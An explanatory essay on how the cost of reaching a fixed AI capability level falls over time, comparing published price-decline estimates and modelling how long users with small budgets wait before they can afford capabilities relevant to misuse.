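# The falling price of AI capability and what it means for access by misusers

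## What it means to reach a capability at a given cost

The cost of an AI capability is the money a user must spend on running AI models to get a given level of performance. The cost of a fixed level of performance falls quickly, because newer models do the same work for less, but the best performance on sale often costs more than the previous best did. A dangerous ability may therefore be affordable only to well-funded users when it first appears, then become affordable to people with small budgets a year or two later. Anyone predicting harm from AI has to decide which of those moments to predict.

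Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train a language model once, at great expense, and then run it for paying customers. Running a trained model is called inference. Providers measure it in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word, and charge separately for the tokens a customer sends (input) and the tokens the model produces (output). Prices vary widely. Among the models in *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that analyse data, a million input tokens cost between $0.06 and $10 on 6 October 2026, and a million output tokens cost between $0.40 and $50. Some developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, also publish a model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented machines.

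Most recent models reason at length before they answer, and users can often choose how much by setting the reasoning effort. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has five effort levels, all at the same token price. In its profile of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reports a score of 43 on its general index at the lowest level and 57 at the highest. The model's output over the whole test grows from 10.3 million tokens to 54.3 million.

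A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer, regulator or forecaster has set in advance, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. Whether a model reaches a threshold depends on how much its user is willing to pay. If the threshold were 50 on that index, Astra would be below it at low effort and above it at medium effort, where it scores 52.

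### Why the price of a token is not the cost of a task

The bill for one request is the input price times the number of input tokens, plus the output price times the number of output tokens. A price list doesn't show how many tokens a model will use, so a model with lower list prices can still cost more. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but the full workload cost $643 with Flash and $527 with GPT-5.2. The model with the lower list price cost more in 55 of 252 comparisons. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, reports that a later version of the study found the same in roughly one in three of 336 comparisons.

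Most of the discrepancy comes from reasoning that the user never sees. Providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens at the output rate, and models differ enormously in how many they use. On one competition problem that both models solved, GPT-5.2 used a few hundred, while Gemini 3 Flash used more than 11,000. When Chen and colleagues set the cost of reasoning tokens to zero, 70% of the ranking reversals disappeared. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that hidden reasoning accounted for 94.7% of spending on generated tokens in the median reasoning run.

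Token prices also distort cost comparisons in smaller ways. Models split text into tokens differently. In *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of software that picks a model for each request, the same prompts came to about twice as many tokens for Qwen-3.5-9B as for OpenAI's models. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, a comparison from the time of Grok 4, found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed models, which sometimes cancelled out their lower token price. A higher token price can also overstate the increase in cost. Astra's token price is 2.5 times that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found it only about 60% more expensive per task on its general index, because Astra uses fewer tokens.

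Models also fail, and failed attempts cost money. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coding agent, working from the original bug report, fixed one bug in 47% of runs at low effort and 99% at high effort. A user who chose low effort for that bug because each run was cheaper would pay for about two runs per fix, on average.

### Score curves

A curve of score against spending describes a model better than its price does. Tom Cunningham's *Metrics of Agent Ability*, a July 2026 note from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, starts from a function s(x), which gives the score an agent reaches when its user spends x. Spending can mean money, tokens or time, but in what follows it means money.

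One can read the curve by fixing a budget x and looking up the score s(x), or by fixing a target score and looking up the least spending that reaches it. The inverse function s⁻¹ gives this spending.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 160 accounting tasks with budgets of $1, $5, $10 or $50 per task. With $1, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the grading criteria, while Muse Spark 1.1, a rival model, met 47.2%. With $50, Fable was slightly ahead at 55.2%, because Muse Spark gained only 4.7 points over the whole range. Which model is cheaper depends on the target score. A score of 45% costs at most $1 per task with Muse Spark and more than that with Fable. A score of 55% costs $50 or a little less with Fable, and Muse Spark does not reach it at any budget tested.

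As that last case shows, the inverse reading gives a finite answer only if the model can reach the target at all. If each new generation of models only did the same work for less money, every curve would shift to the left, and the spending needed for a fixed score would capture all the improvement. Cunningham thinks progress probably involves more than this, since new models also seem to reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any cost.

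The METR note covers several other measures. If a curve flattens early, the score at a generous budget is enough. If it keeps climbing, it helps to report the slope, meaning how much the score rises when spending doubles again. One can also subtract the cost from the value of the score, or compare the agent with a human. The comparison can give the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person given the same money, or how many times more the person would cost for the same result. These comparisons are useful for employers. For misuse, the threshold is already a fixed score and the misuser has a more or less fixed budget, so the cost of reaching a given score and the score at a given budget are mostly enough.

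### The cost-capability frontier

Because users can switch models, the capability available at a given budget is the best score that any accessible model reaches for that amount. The cost-capability frontier is the curve of these best scores. If s(x) is the score a model reaches at budget x, the frontier F(x) is the maximum of s(x) over all accessible models. On the frontier, the fixed-budget score is the height at a given budget, and the fixed-score cost is the smallest budget at which the curve reaches a given score. Peak capability is the frontier's highest point, the best score any accessible model reaches at any price.

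Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, ran fourteen models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, and recorded what an average attempt cost. Six of the models form the frontier of full-length runs:

| Model | Cost per attempt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $1.37 | 12.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $21.16 | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $38.65 | 39.0% |
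| GPT-6.1 Sol | $52.12 | 41.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $75.70 | 41.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $105.08 | 54.6% |

A user who can spend $60 per attempt gets a score of 41.2%, and reaching 50% takes $105. For each of the other eight models, a cheaper one scored higher. These eight include GPT-6 Astra, which came second overall with 44.2% but cost $234.63 per attempt. The same can happen to models meant as a compromise between performance and cost. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* presented GPT-5.6 Terra as such a compromise, between the larger Sol and the cheaper Luna. But Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that for every Terra setting, some setting of Sol or Luna was better at no extra cost or as good for less.

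The table understates what small budgets can achieve because every row is a full-length run. Cole and colleagues also ran six of the models under shorter time limits. With 1/32 of its full time, GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $1.40 per attempt and scored 14.7%, which is higher than DeepSeek's score at the same cost and Kimi's at fifteen times the cost. An accurate frontier needs to cover every model at every setting and count every cost. Cunningham argues that x should include expenses such as running experiments, but the OWE-Bench figures leave out the cost of the specialised processors supplied in seven of the tasks, which some models used for hundreds of hours.

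The best score available rarely rises smoothly with spending. The developer Simon Willison describes a chart of Artificial Analysis scores on which the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash reaches 50 for about $0.028 a task, and every model that beats it costs between $0.40 and $3. On that chart, a budget of $0.10 a task buys no higher score than $0.028 does.

### Paying for failures

For tasks that either succeed or fail, one formula puts price and failure together. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the cost-of-pass of a model on a problem as

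cost-of-pass = C / R

where C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The reasoning is that of repeated coin tosses. If each attempt succeeds with probability R, independently of the others, a user needs 1/R attempts on average before the first success, and each costs C. A model that charges $10 and succeeds one time in ten has a cost-of-pass of $100. A model that charges $60 and succeeds nine times in ten comes to about $67, so it is the better buy in spite of its price. When R is zero the cost-of-pass is infinite.

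A model that is cheaper per attempt often costs less per correct answer too, even if it fails more often. Moon gave 30 problems from a 2026 mathematics competition to several models. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 at an average of 2.3 cents per attempt, or 2.5 cents per correct answer. Claude Fable 5 solved all 30, at 21.6 cents per correct answer.

It is a strong assumption, though, that retrying will eventually work. Terra had one attempt at each problem, so these figures don't show whether more attempts would solve the two it missed. An average success rate of 50% could mean a 50% chance on every task, in which case paying for more attempts would eventually solve them all. It could also mean certain success on half the tasks and certain failure on the rest, and then more attempts would not help. Erol and colleagues deal with this by computing the cost-of-pass separately for each problem, using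 the cheapest model for that problem. They also let the user hire a human expert, which keeps the cost finite when no model can do the job, but a misuser may have no such expert to turn to.

Someone also has to recognise which attempts succeeded. In OWE-Bench, choosing among eight attempts by their scores on the practice cases achieved only about half the gain that perfect selection would have. In a real attack, the attempts may also not be independent, since a failed break-in can alert the victim.

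### One threshold, two dates

The following figures are invented. Suppose that a threshold ability corresponds to a certain score, and that inference costs $2,000 a task when a model first reaches that score. If the cost of reaching it then falls 13-fold a year, a pace in line with recent measurements, it will be about $154 a task after one year and $12 after two. A user who can spend $5,000 a task can afford the ability on the first day, while a user who can spend $100 can afford it after about 14 months.

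*Razavi-Bench* (Zhang, Toomey and Jang, 2026) gives a harmless example of the same kind. The test has 50 questions about analog circuits, with three attempts at each. Claude Fable 5 was the first model to score 90%, in June 2026, and the full set of answers cost $79.33. In November, a model called Hy4 passed the same mark for $4.77. Someone with $20 to spend could not have reached 90% in June but could have by November.

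Budgets in the invented example are per task, so a group with $5,000 in total and a plan that takes 50 such tasks has $100 for each, the same as the late user. Failures also affect when each user can reach the capability. If a $2,000 attempt works half the time, the expected cost of a success, or cost-of-pass, is $4,000. The richer user can then pay for two attempts and has a 75% chance that at least one works, while the user with $100 waits about 17 months for the cost-of-pass to fall to $100.

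The date when AI crosses the threshold therefore depends on the price allowed. It is day one if any price counts, and more than a year later if the price must be $100. By then, the most capable models will probably have new abilities that the poorer user again cannot afford. Which date a forecast of misuse should use depends on how much money the likely misusers have, and on whether they can access the cheap models once the price has fallen far enough.

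## Measurements of how fast the price of a fixed score falls

The faster the cost of a fixed score falls, the sooner a user with little money can afford that level of capability. Published estimates of the fall range from less than twofold a year to more than a thousandfold, largely because researchers price different things and follow different scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, made the broadest recent estimate, a fall of about 13-fold a year.

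### Epoch AI's estimate

In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) and his co-author Luke Emberson tracked five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. This measured how the cost-capability frontier moved towards lower budgets at a fixed score. A summary of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), puts the average fall in price at about 47% a quarter.

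If a price falls 47% in a quarter, 53% of it remains. After four such quarters 0.53⁴, or about 0.079, remains, and 1/0.079 is roughly 13. In general, a quarterly fall of q gives a yearly factor of

1 / (1 − q)⁴

so a modest difference between quarterly rates becomes a large one over a year:

| Scores followed | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13-fold |
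| Games | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| Any score, when a model first reaches it | 66% | 75-fold |
| The same score two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

The last two rows matter most for access. If the rate slows evenly over the two years between them, the cost of a newly reached score falls about 37-fold in the first year and a little over ninefold in the second. The user with $100 in the earlier invented example, who waited 14 months for a 20-fold fall, would then wait between nine and ten months. For an ability that models have had for two years, the next 20-fold fall would take almost two years.

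Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium while only its models can reach a score, and that competition then removes the premium. Another, simpler reason may be that the first model to reach a score is usually a flagship, built to be good rather than cheap, so the series starts from an unusually high price.

Their best-known example is GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. A score of 75% cost about $0.30 a question at the end of January 2025. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. That is at least 80-fold a year, far steeper than the average.

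Roodman and Bye call the January 2025 model o3, but the model OpenAI released on 31 January was o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative. The full o3 went on sale in April. The price records in Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) are consistent with this, as they list o3-mini among the models that entered the market in February 2025. The 725-fold fall therefore starts from a model that OpenAI had already designed to be cheap, which makes it more impressive than the same fall from a flagship model's price.

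The summary also says the 13-fold rate held over five years, but the detailed data cover only the last three. Stewart (2026), in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gives the 47% figure for those three years. Roodman and Bye have only what they call coarser evidence for the period back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3, and it suggests a similar pace. They also warn against reading any of the numbers as exact.

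### Estimates per token

Earlier estimates mostly measured the price of tokens. In late 2024, Guido Appenzeller of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that the cost of an equally capable model was falling about tenfold a year. Epoch AI published its first study of the question, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025), in March 2025. Adamczewski, Ben Cottier and two colleagues used the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks as milestones. For each milestone, they tracked the lowest token price at which any model could match the score, and fitted a trend.

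GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in March 2023, at $37.50 per million tokens. By March 2024 Anthropic's small model Claude 3 Haiku matched that score for $0.50, and by December 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4 did so for $0.12. The fitted trend for this score is a 40-fold fall in price per year. The decline was uneven, because Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had already brought the price down to $0.13 in May 2024 and it barely fell over the next seven months.

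Across all milestones, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. In Epoch AI's data, the slow end matches GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, a programming test, where the trend price fell from $2.42 to $0.09 in 18 months. The fast end matches GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, where the trend price fell about 53-fold, from $11.09 to $0.21, but in only seven months and across four models. The 900-fold figure comes from extrapolating that seven-month fall to a full year, and Epoch AI itself doubted that the fastest drops would persist.

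Zhu's own estimate is far lower than any of these. He matched 21,024 posted prices to benchmark scores and measured how the list price of a token changed between January 2025 and July 2026 for models of the same capability. His main estimate is that the price fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. He used a hedonic index, which separates the effect of quality on price from the effect of time using a regression. The index covers the whole market, including expensive models.

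Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest tokens alone, and even that fell slowly. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price fell about 1.6-fold a year. Among those above the 75th percentile, it fell 2.3-fold. Both thresholds were low by 2026 standards, since 268 of the models in his data exceeded the first in July 2026 and 258 exceeded the second.

In his data, companies rarely cut the price of a model they already sell, so an index that follows each model's own price falls only 7% a year. The rest of the decline comes from new models that cost about as much as the ones they surpass. Half the total decline came in two months: February 2025, largely because of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and September 2025, largely because of GPT-5 mini and nano. There was no decline from January to July 2026. A user with a small budget is therefore likely to gain an ability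 when a cheap model comes out, after months of little change.

### Estimates per task

A user pays for every token a task takes, so several researchers have priced the whole job. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, took archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the tokens that each model used on a benchmark. They then fitted

log P = β₀ + β₁ · logit(s) + β₂ · t

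where P is the cost of running the benchmark, s is the score, t is the date in years, and logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)) stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where extra points are hard to win. The coefficient β₂ captures how the cost changes over time at an unchanged score. With natural logarithms, the cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year.

Gundlach and colleagues kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. For these, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. Their summary figure, revised in March 2026, is 5- to 10-fold a year. SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, is the closest of the three benchmarks to a hacker's skills. The central estimate there is a 4.7-fold fall a year, but it rests on 13 observations, and the 90% interval runs from a rise in cost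 to a 32-fold fall.

Other estimates are both higher and lower. Gundlach and colleagues quote figures showing that cost-of-pass, the expected spending per correct answer, fell 24.5-fold per year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold per year on a harder one. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code, the cost of a given score has halved about every two months, or fallen about 64-fold per year.

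*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) calculates the price of a full run of the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. It tracks the cheapest model that reached each of several scores over time. The median price fall across those scores was 73-fold a year. The average, which gave more weight to scores whose trends could be estimated more precisely, was 32,000-fold a year. Most of that average came from the score of 20, where the series began with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which had a high price per token and used a great many tokens. Without that score, the weighted average is 27-fold a year.

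CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 post from a neuroscience software company, found that the price of reaching a given level on the same index fell from $1.22 per task in February to $0.022 six months later. The company wanted a model to read about ten thousand scientific papers and report which ones reused certain datasets. In August this cost a little over $100. At March prices it would have cost several thousand dollars, and a year earlier no model on sale could do it to the same standard.

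The decline seems to have continued since. Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the index score of GPT-6 Astra, then about two months old, at roughly 15% of the cost per task.

### Why the estimates disagree

The studies imply very different waits for the same 20-fold fall:

| Study | What it prices | Fall per year | Wait for a 20-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
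| Zhu | Tokens, whole market | 1.7-fold | About 6 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run | 5- to 10-fold | 16–22 months |
| Roodman and Bye | A benchmark question | 13-fold | 14 months |
| Ruiloba Portilla | A run of a general index | 73-fold (median) | 8 months |
| Adamczewski | Tokens, cheapest model | 9- to 900-fold | 5–16 months |

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rate is lower than Adamczewski's. They count the tokens used, they start a year later and so miss the early market, and they include almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Counting tokens should lower the rate in principle, because newer models often use more tokens per answer. Chen and colleagues found cases where the model with the lower list price cost up to 28 times more. But token use can't explain most of the gap. Ruiloba Portilla compared his estimate of a 73-fold fall per index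 run with another researcher's estimate of an 82-fold fall per token, and the two are close.

The age of the score explains more. Roodman and Bye's rate drops from 75-fold to 4.7-fold as a score gets older. Gundlach and colleagues see a similar gap when they group models by GPQA Diamond score, with cost falling 31-fold a year in the highest band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Studies of recently reached scores will therefore report steeper declines than studies of scores that cheap models passed long ago, even if both are right. Many models soon cleared Zhu's modest thresholds, which may partly explain why the price of even his cheapest tokens fell so slowly.

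Results also depend on the regression method used to fit the trend. The data are scattered because models come out at irregular dates and with odd prices. An ordinary regression treats the scatter as error in the prices, an inverse regression treats it as error in the dates, and an orthogonal regression splits it between them. On Aider Polyglot, another programming benchmark, the three methods give halving times of 2.43, 1.03 and 1.41 months from the same data, equivalent to yearly falls of about 31-fold, 3,200-fold and 370-fold. With data this noisy, an estimated yearly fall in the hundreds or thousands shows little more than that the price is falling fast.

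The last difference is whether a measurement tracks the cheapest model or the typical one. When Gundlach and colleagues include models that no careful buyer would choose, the yearly price fall shrinks from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold on GPQA Diamond and from 11.7-fold to 7-fold on the mathematics problems. Zhu's main index averages over everything on sale. That suits a statistician measuring inflation, but a misuser looking for the cheapest way to do one thing faces something closer to Epoch's figure, provided they can get the cheapest model.

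Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but his data couldn't show whether it had risen or fallen. He had only one count of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and his data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's frontier, so his result doesn't contradict Epoch's.

The price of an ability probably falls faster than 13-fold a year in the first year after a flagship model reaches it, and more slowly once several generations of models have had it.

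### Causes of the decline

The computing a model does for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters it uses, so the most direct way to make a token cheaper is to use fewer parameters. Developers do this by training a small model on more text than would be efficient if training were the only expense. This makes training more expensive but every later use cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the ratio of models' actual size to the size that would make the best use of their training budget falls by about half every 15 months.

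A model can also have many parameters but use few of them for each token. Mixture-of-experts models do this by passing each token through only a few of many specialised parts. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion per token, while the smaller gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion. The larger model is more than five times the size but uses only about 40% more parameters per token. Among open-weight models, Gundlach and colleagues found mixture-of-experts designs along much of the frontier at moderate and high budgets, but these models were often newer as well, so the design may not be the only reason they were there.

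Distillation moves ability from large models into small ones. A developer has a strong model produce worked answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them. The small model doesn't have to discover the methods by itself, which is often the expensive part. Because the worked answers are model output, falling prices make them cheaper to produce, as Ruiloba Portilla points out. One round of price cuts can therefore help bring about the next.

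Later reasoning models may also save money by needing fewer steps to reach the same answer. Better serving software adds further savings. A chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, and a provider that handles many requests at once can fetch them once for all of those requests. Providers can also store the processed form of a long prompt that a customer sends repeatedly, instead of processing it again each time.

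Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate technical progress from hardware and from competition. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so hosting companies can't add much to the cost of running it, and its price should follow the technology. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of a given score from open-weight models fell about 4.6-fold a year. Hardware improvements account for a factor of about 1.4, on an estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls 30% a year. Dividing one by the other leaves about 3.2. The remaining gap between the open-weight rate and the rate for all models is a rough measure of shrinking profit margins. The yearly fall on each benchmark then breaks down as

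GPQA Diamond: 5.3 ≈ 3.2 (algorithms) × 1.4 (hardware) × 1.2 (competition)

competition mathematics: 11.7 ≈ 3.3 (algorithms) × 1.4 (hardware) × 2.5 (competition)

Algorithms cut the price about threefold a year on both benchmarks, while the effect of competition differs a lot between them. "Algorithms" here covers everything except hardware and profit margins, including better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. The estimate is imprecise, with a 90% interval on GPQA Diamond from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year.

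These causes matter for misuse because they would not all stop at the same time. A price war can end, and a company can raise its prices. But once a developer has published a small model that can do the same work as an older, larger one, anyone with a copy can keep running it.

### The rising cost of the best score

The price of the best available performance, by contrast, has risen. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the cost of running the record-holding model on each of their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

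The two trends are compatible because the last few points of a score can take far more inference. In their illustration, the price of inference falls tenfold while a 1% improvement takes 100 times as much inference, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. An extreme case was an early version of OpenAI's o3, which at its highest setting cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier attributed the tension between the trends to reasoning models, which improve on many tasks as users spend more on running them.

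Token prices for flagship models have also risen. The investor Tunguz reports that Claude Fable 5 launched at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Anthropic's previous flagship, and that the output price of Google's flagship Gemini rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations.

Part of the apparent progress therefore comes from extra spending. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues find that the frontier improves at about half its apparent speed when the cost of a run is held constant. Under a tight budget, progress on that test had nearly stopped by late 2025. The results differ on the other two benchmarks. Users with small budgets stay close behind the frontier where extra spending raises scores only a little. On the mathematics problems, for example, a model that cost $0.10 to run matched what a $1.00 model had achieved about three months earlier.

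The 3- to 18-fold range is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. It also covers the first wave of reasoning models, when developers were just learning to raise scores by spending more on inference. By late 2026 the results were more mixed. Cost per task rose 60% from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, a much smaller increase, and within months GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score for a fraction of the cost.

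The rise matters because it sets the price from which each decline begins. The more the first model to cross a threshold costs to run, the further the price has to fall before a poorer user can afford the same result. Whether these costs can be a lasting barrier is disputed. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues from falling prices that they may not be.

### Limits of the price series

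If benchmark questions leak into a model's training data, the model can score above its real level. A cheap new model may then match an older model's score but not its ability in practice, which makes the price of that ability seem to fall faster than it does.

To look for signs of leakage in the ten benchmarks that anchor his capability scale, Zhu checked whether each one behaved differently for models from different years, after allowing for their overall ability. Six of the nine he could test did. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of models, but it slowed the estimated fall in price from 40% to 29% a year under his main method and from 59% to 32% under another. This suggests that some of the measured decline may not be real. However, the difference under the main method could be due to chance, and models from different years differ in more than their exposure to test questions.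 The result also doesn't show how much Epoch's 13-fold figure would shrink, since Epoch used a different method.

Small models may also match large ones on common tasks but fail on unusual ones. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues, who found that models below a certain size can't learn rare, complex tasks however much data they see, because common tasks use up their capacity. Results on the long engineering tasks of OWE-Bench suggest something similar. DeepSeek V4 Flash does well on a general index for its price, but its successor scored less than a quarter as much as Claude Fable 5.2 on OWE-Bench. A dangerous project is more likely to resemble those long tasks than an exam, so its cost may fall later than the cost of a good exam score.

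It is also unclear how far prices reflect costs. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's summary, objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the decline may be a subsidy to users. In late July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, which Tunguz read as either an attempt to win customers or a real breakthrough in cost. In an 18-month series that ends with Luna, that cut alone nearly triples the factor by which prices fall each year. Open-weight prices are better evidence of costs, because a company that only hosts someone else's model has less reason to sell at a loss. They fall nearly as fast as prices for all models on GPQA Diamond, but less than half as fast on the mathematics problems (4.7-fold against 11.7-fold).

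A subsidised price helps a misuser as much as a low underlying cost would, for as long as the subsidy lasts. Some users also pay less than the list price, because providers discount repeated prompts and work that can wait. Many providers set their ordinary prices for customers who want quick replies, as discussed under *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*. Someone who can leave a job running overnight may therefore pay less than these series suggest.

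The most serious gap is that none of Epoch's five benchmarks tests a dangerous capability. GPQA Diamond includes biology and chemistry, but answering multiple-choice questions is very different from making a pathogen, and so is solving a chess puzzle from breaking into a network. The rate also varies by subject. A 20-fold fall takes about 18 months at the slowest rate, for games, and about 12 months at the fastest, for mathematics. The software benchmark, which is the closest to hacking, has too little data to show that the price is falling at all. Applying the 13-fold rate to cyberattacks or biological weapons therefore means extrapolating from exams and games.

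## Models of how capability spreads to smaller budgets

When AI gets cheaper, poorer users gain access to existing capabilities, and richer users get better performance for the money they already spend. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls these the access effect and the performance effect. In its model, an investor who spends i dollars on computing to train an AI model gets a performance of p = f(i). Cheaper chips and better training methods raise f from year to year, so the investor can get the same performance for less money or better performance for the same money. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

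### Capability X

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with a hypothetical "Capability X", which a model has once its performance passes a certain level. They compare three investors: a large one that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or small academic group. At first, none of them can train a model with Capability X. The large investor can after one round of efficiency gains, the company after two, and the individual after three. Each round also improves the models of those who already have Capability X, so by the time the individual gets it, the large investor's models are much more capable. If X is dangerous, the number of people who could misuse it grows with every round, while new dangerous capabilities keep appearing first in the largest investors' models.

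In the illustration, Pilz and colleagues assume that nobody changes how much they spend, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and methods, and that investors can use only the models they train themselves. They later relax all three assumptions. Large developers have raised their spending much faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which widens their lead. But smaller users can pay for access to someone else's model, download an open-weight one, or steal one.

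That last assumption matters most for misusers. Someone who trains a model has to pay for the whole training run before using it, but a customer who buys inference pays by the task because the developer has already paid for training. On the day the large investor puts capability X on sale, it could therefore reach every customer who can afford to use it for one task.

Both effects also apply to inference. On the cost-capability frontier, the access effect is the fall in the cost of reaching a fixed score, and the performance effect is the rise in the score a fixed budget can achieve. The cost of inference falls roughly 13-fold a year on Epoch AI's benchmarks, faster than the fall of about 3.8-fold a year implied by the ImageNet figures. A rich developer can train a model that nobody else has, but a rich customer can only buy more output from models that are also on sale to others, so the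 customer's lead stops growing once extra spending no longer improves the result.

### The access lag

The access lag is the time between the first crossing of a threshold at any price and the first crossing within a given budget. Suppose a task costs C when a model first crosses the threshold, and the cost of the same result then falls r-fold a year. After t years the task costs C/rᵗ. A user who can spend B per task has to wait until C/rᵗ equals B, and solving for t gives

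access lag = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

For a task that first costs $2,000, the lag in years is:

| How fast the cost falls | Budget of $1,000 | Budget of $100 | Budget of $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 0.4 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 13-fold a year | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 75-fold a year | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Slowing from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The last row uses Roodman and Bye's rates for a newly reached score. If ln(r) falls linearly over time between those rates, the lag T solves 4.32T − 0.69T² = ln(C/B). The slowdown hardly affects the user with $100, who gets access while prices are still falling fast, but it delays access for the user with $10 by about half a year.

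Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the budget, a rough guess at a misuser's budget is often good enough. If the guess is ten times too high, the true lag is 0.9 years longer at the 13-fold rate and 1.4 years longer at the 5-fold rate.

The formula assumes that prices fall smoothly, although they fall in steps. It also assumes that the whole budget goes on inference. If the user with $100 must spend $60 on equipment or on a person to check the results, only $40 remains, and the lag at the 13-fold rate rises from 1.2 to 1.5 years. The misuser must also be able to get the cheap model and use it for the intended purpose, and a provider may refuse to allow this.

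The strongest assumption is that some cheap model will eventually be able to do the job. A separate line of work addresses whether small budgets always catch up.

### Meek models

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, July 2025) compares the best models with "meek" ones, which are trained or run on a fixed budget. It concludes that the meek models catch up, because each increase in computing improves a model by less than the last. Hans Gundlach and Jayson Lynch also worked on *The Price of Progress*.

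Their measure of performance is loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of human-written text. Loss falls as training uses more computing, according to

L(C) = L₀ + A · C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computing and L₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The values they use are L₀ = 1.7, A = 1070 and α = 0.155. With such a small exponent, halving the removable part of the loss takes almost 90 times as much computing.

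They start with training. Two developers each begin with $1,000, enough for a leading model in about 2017. One spends the same amount every year, while the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and training methods that improve 2.8-fold. The first developer's effective computing therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year and the second's about 14-fold, and the gap in loss after t years is

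gap(t) = A · (3.9ᵗ · C₀)^(−α) − A · (14ᵗ · C₀)^(−α)

where C₀ is the computing that $1,000 buys at the start. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap must eventually close, but first it opens. With these numbers it peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it is down to about 0.09, even though the richer developer is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much. The timing depends heavily on α. With an older estimate of 0.057, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

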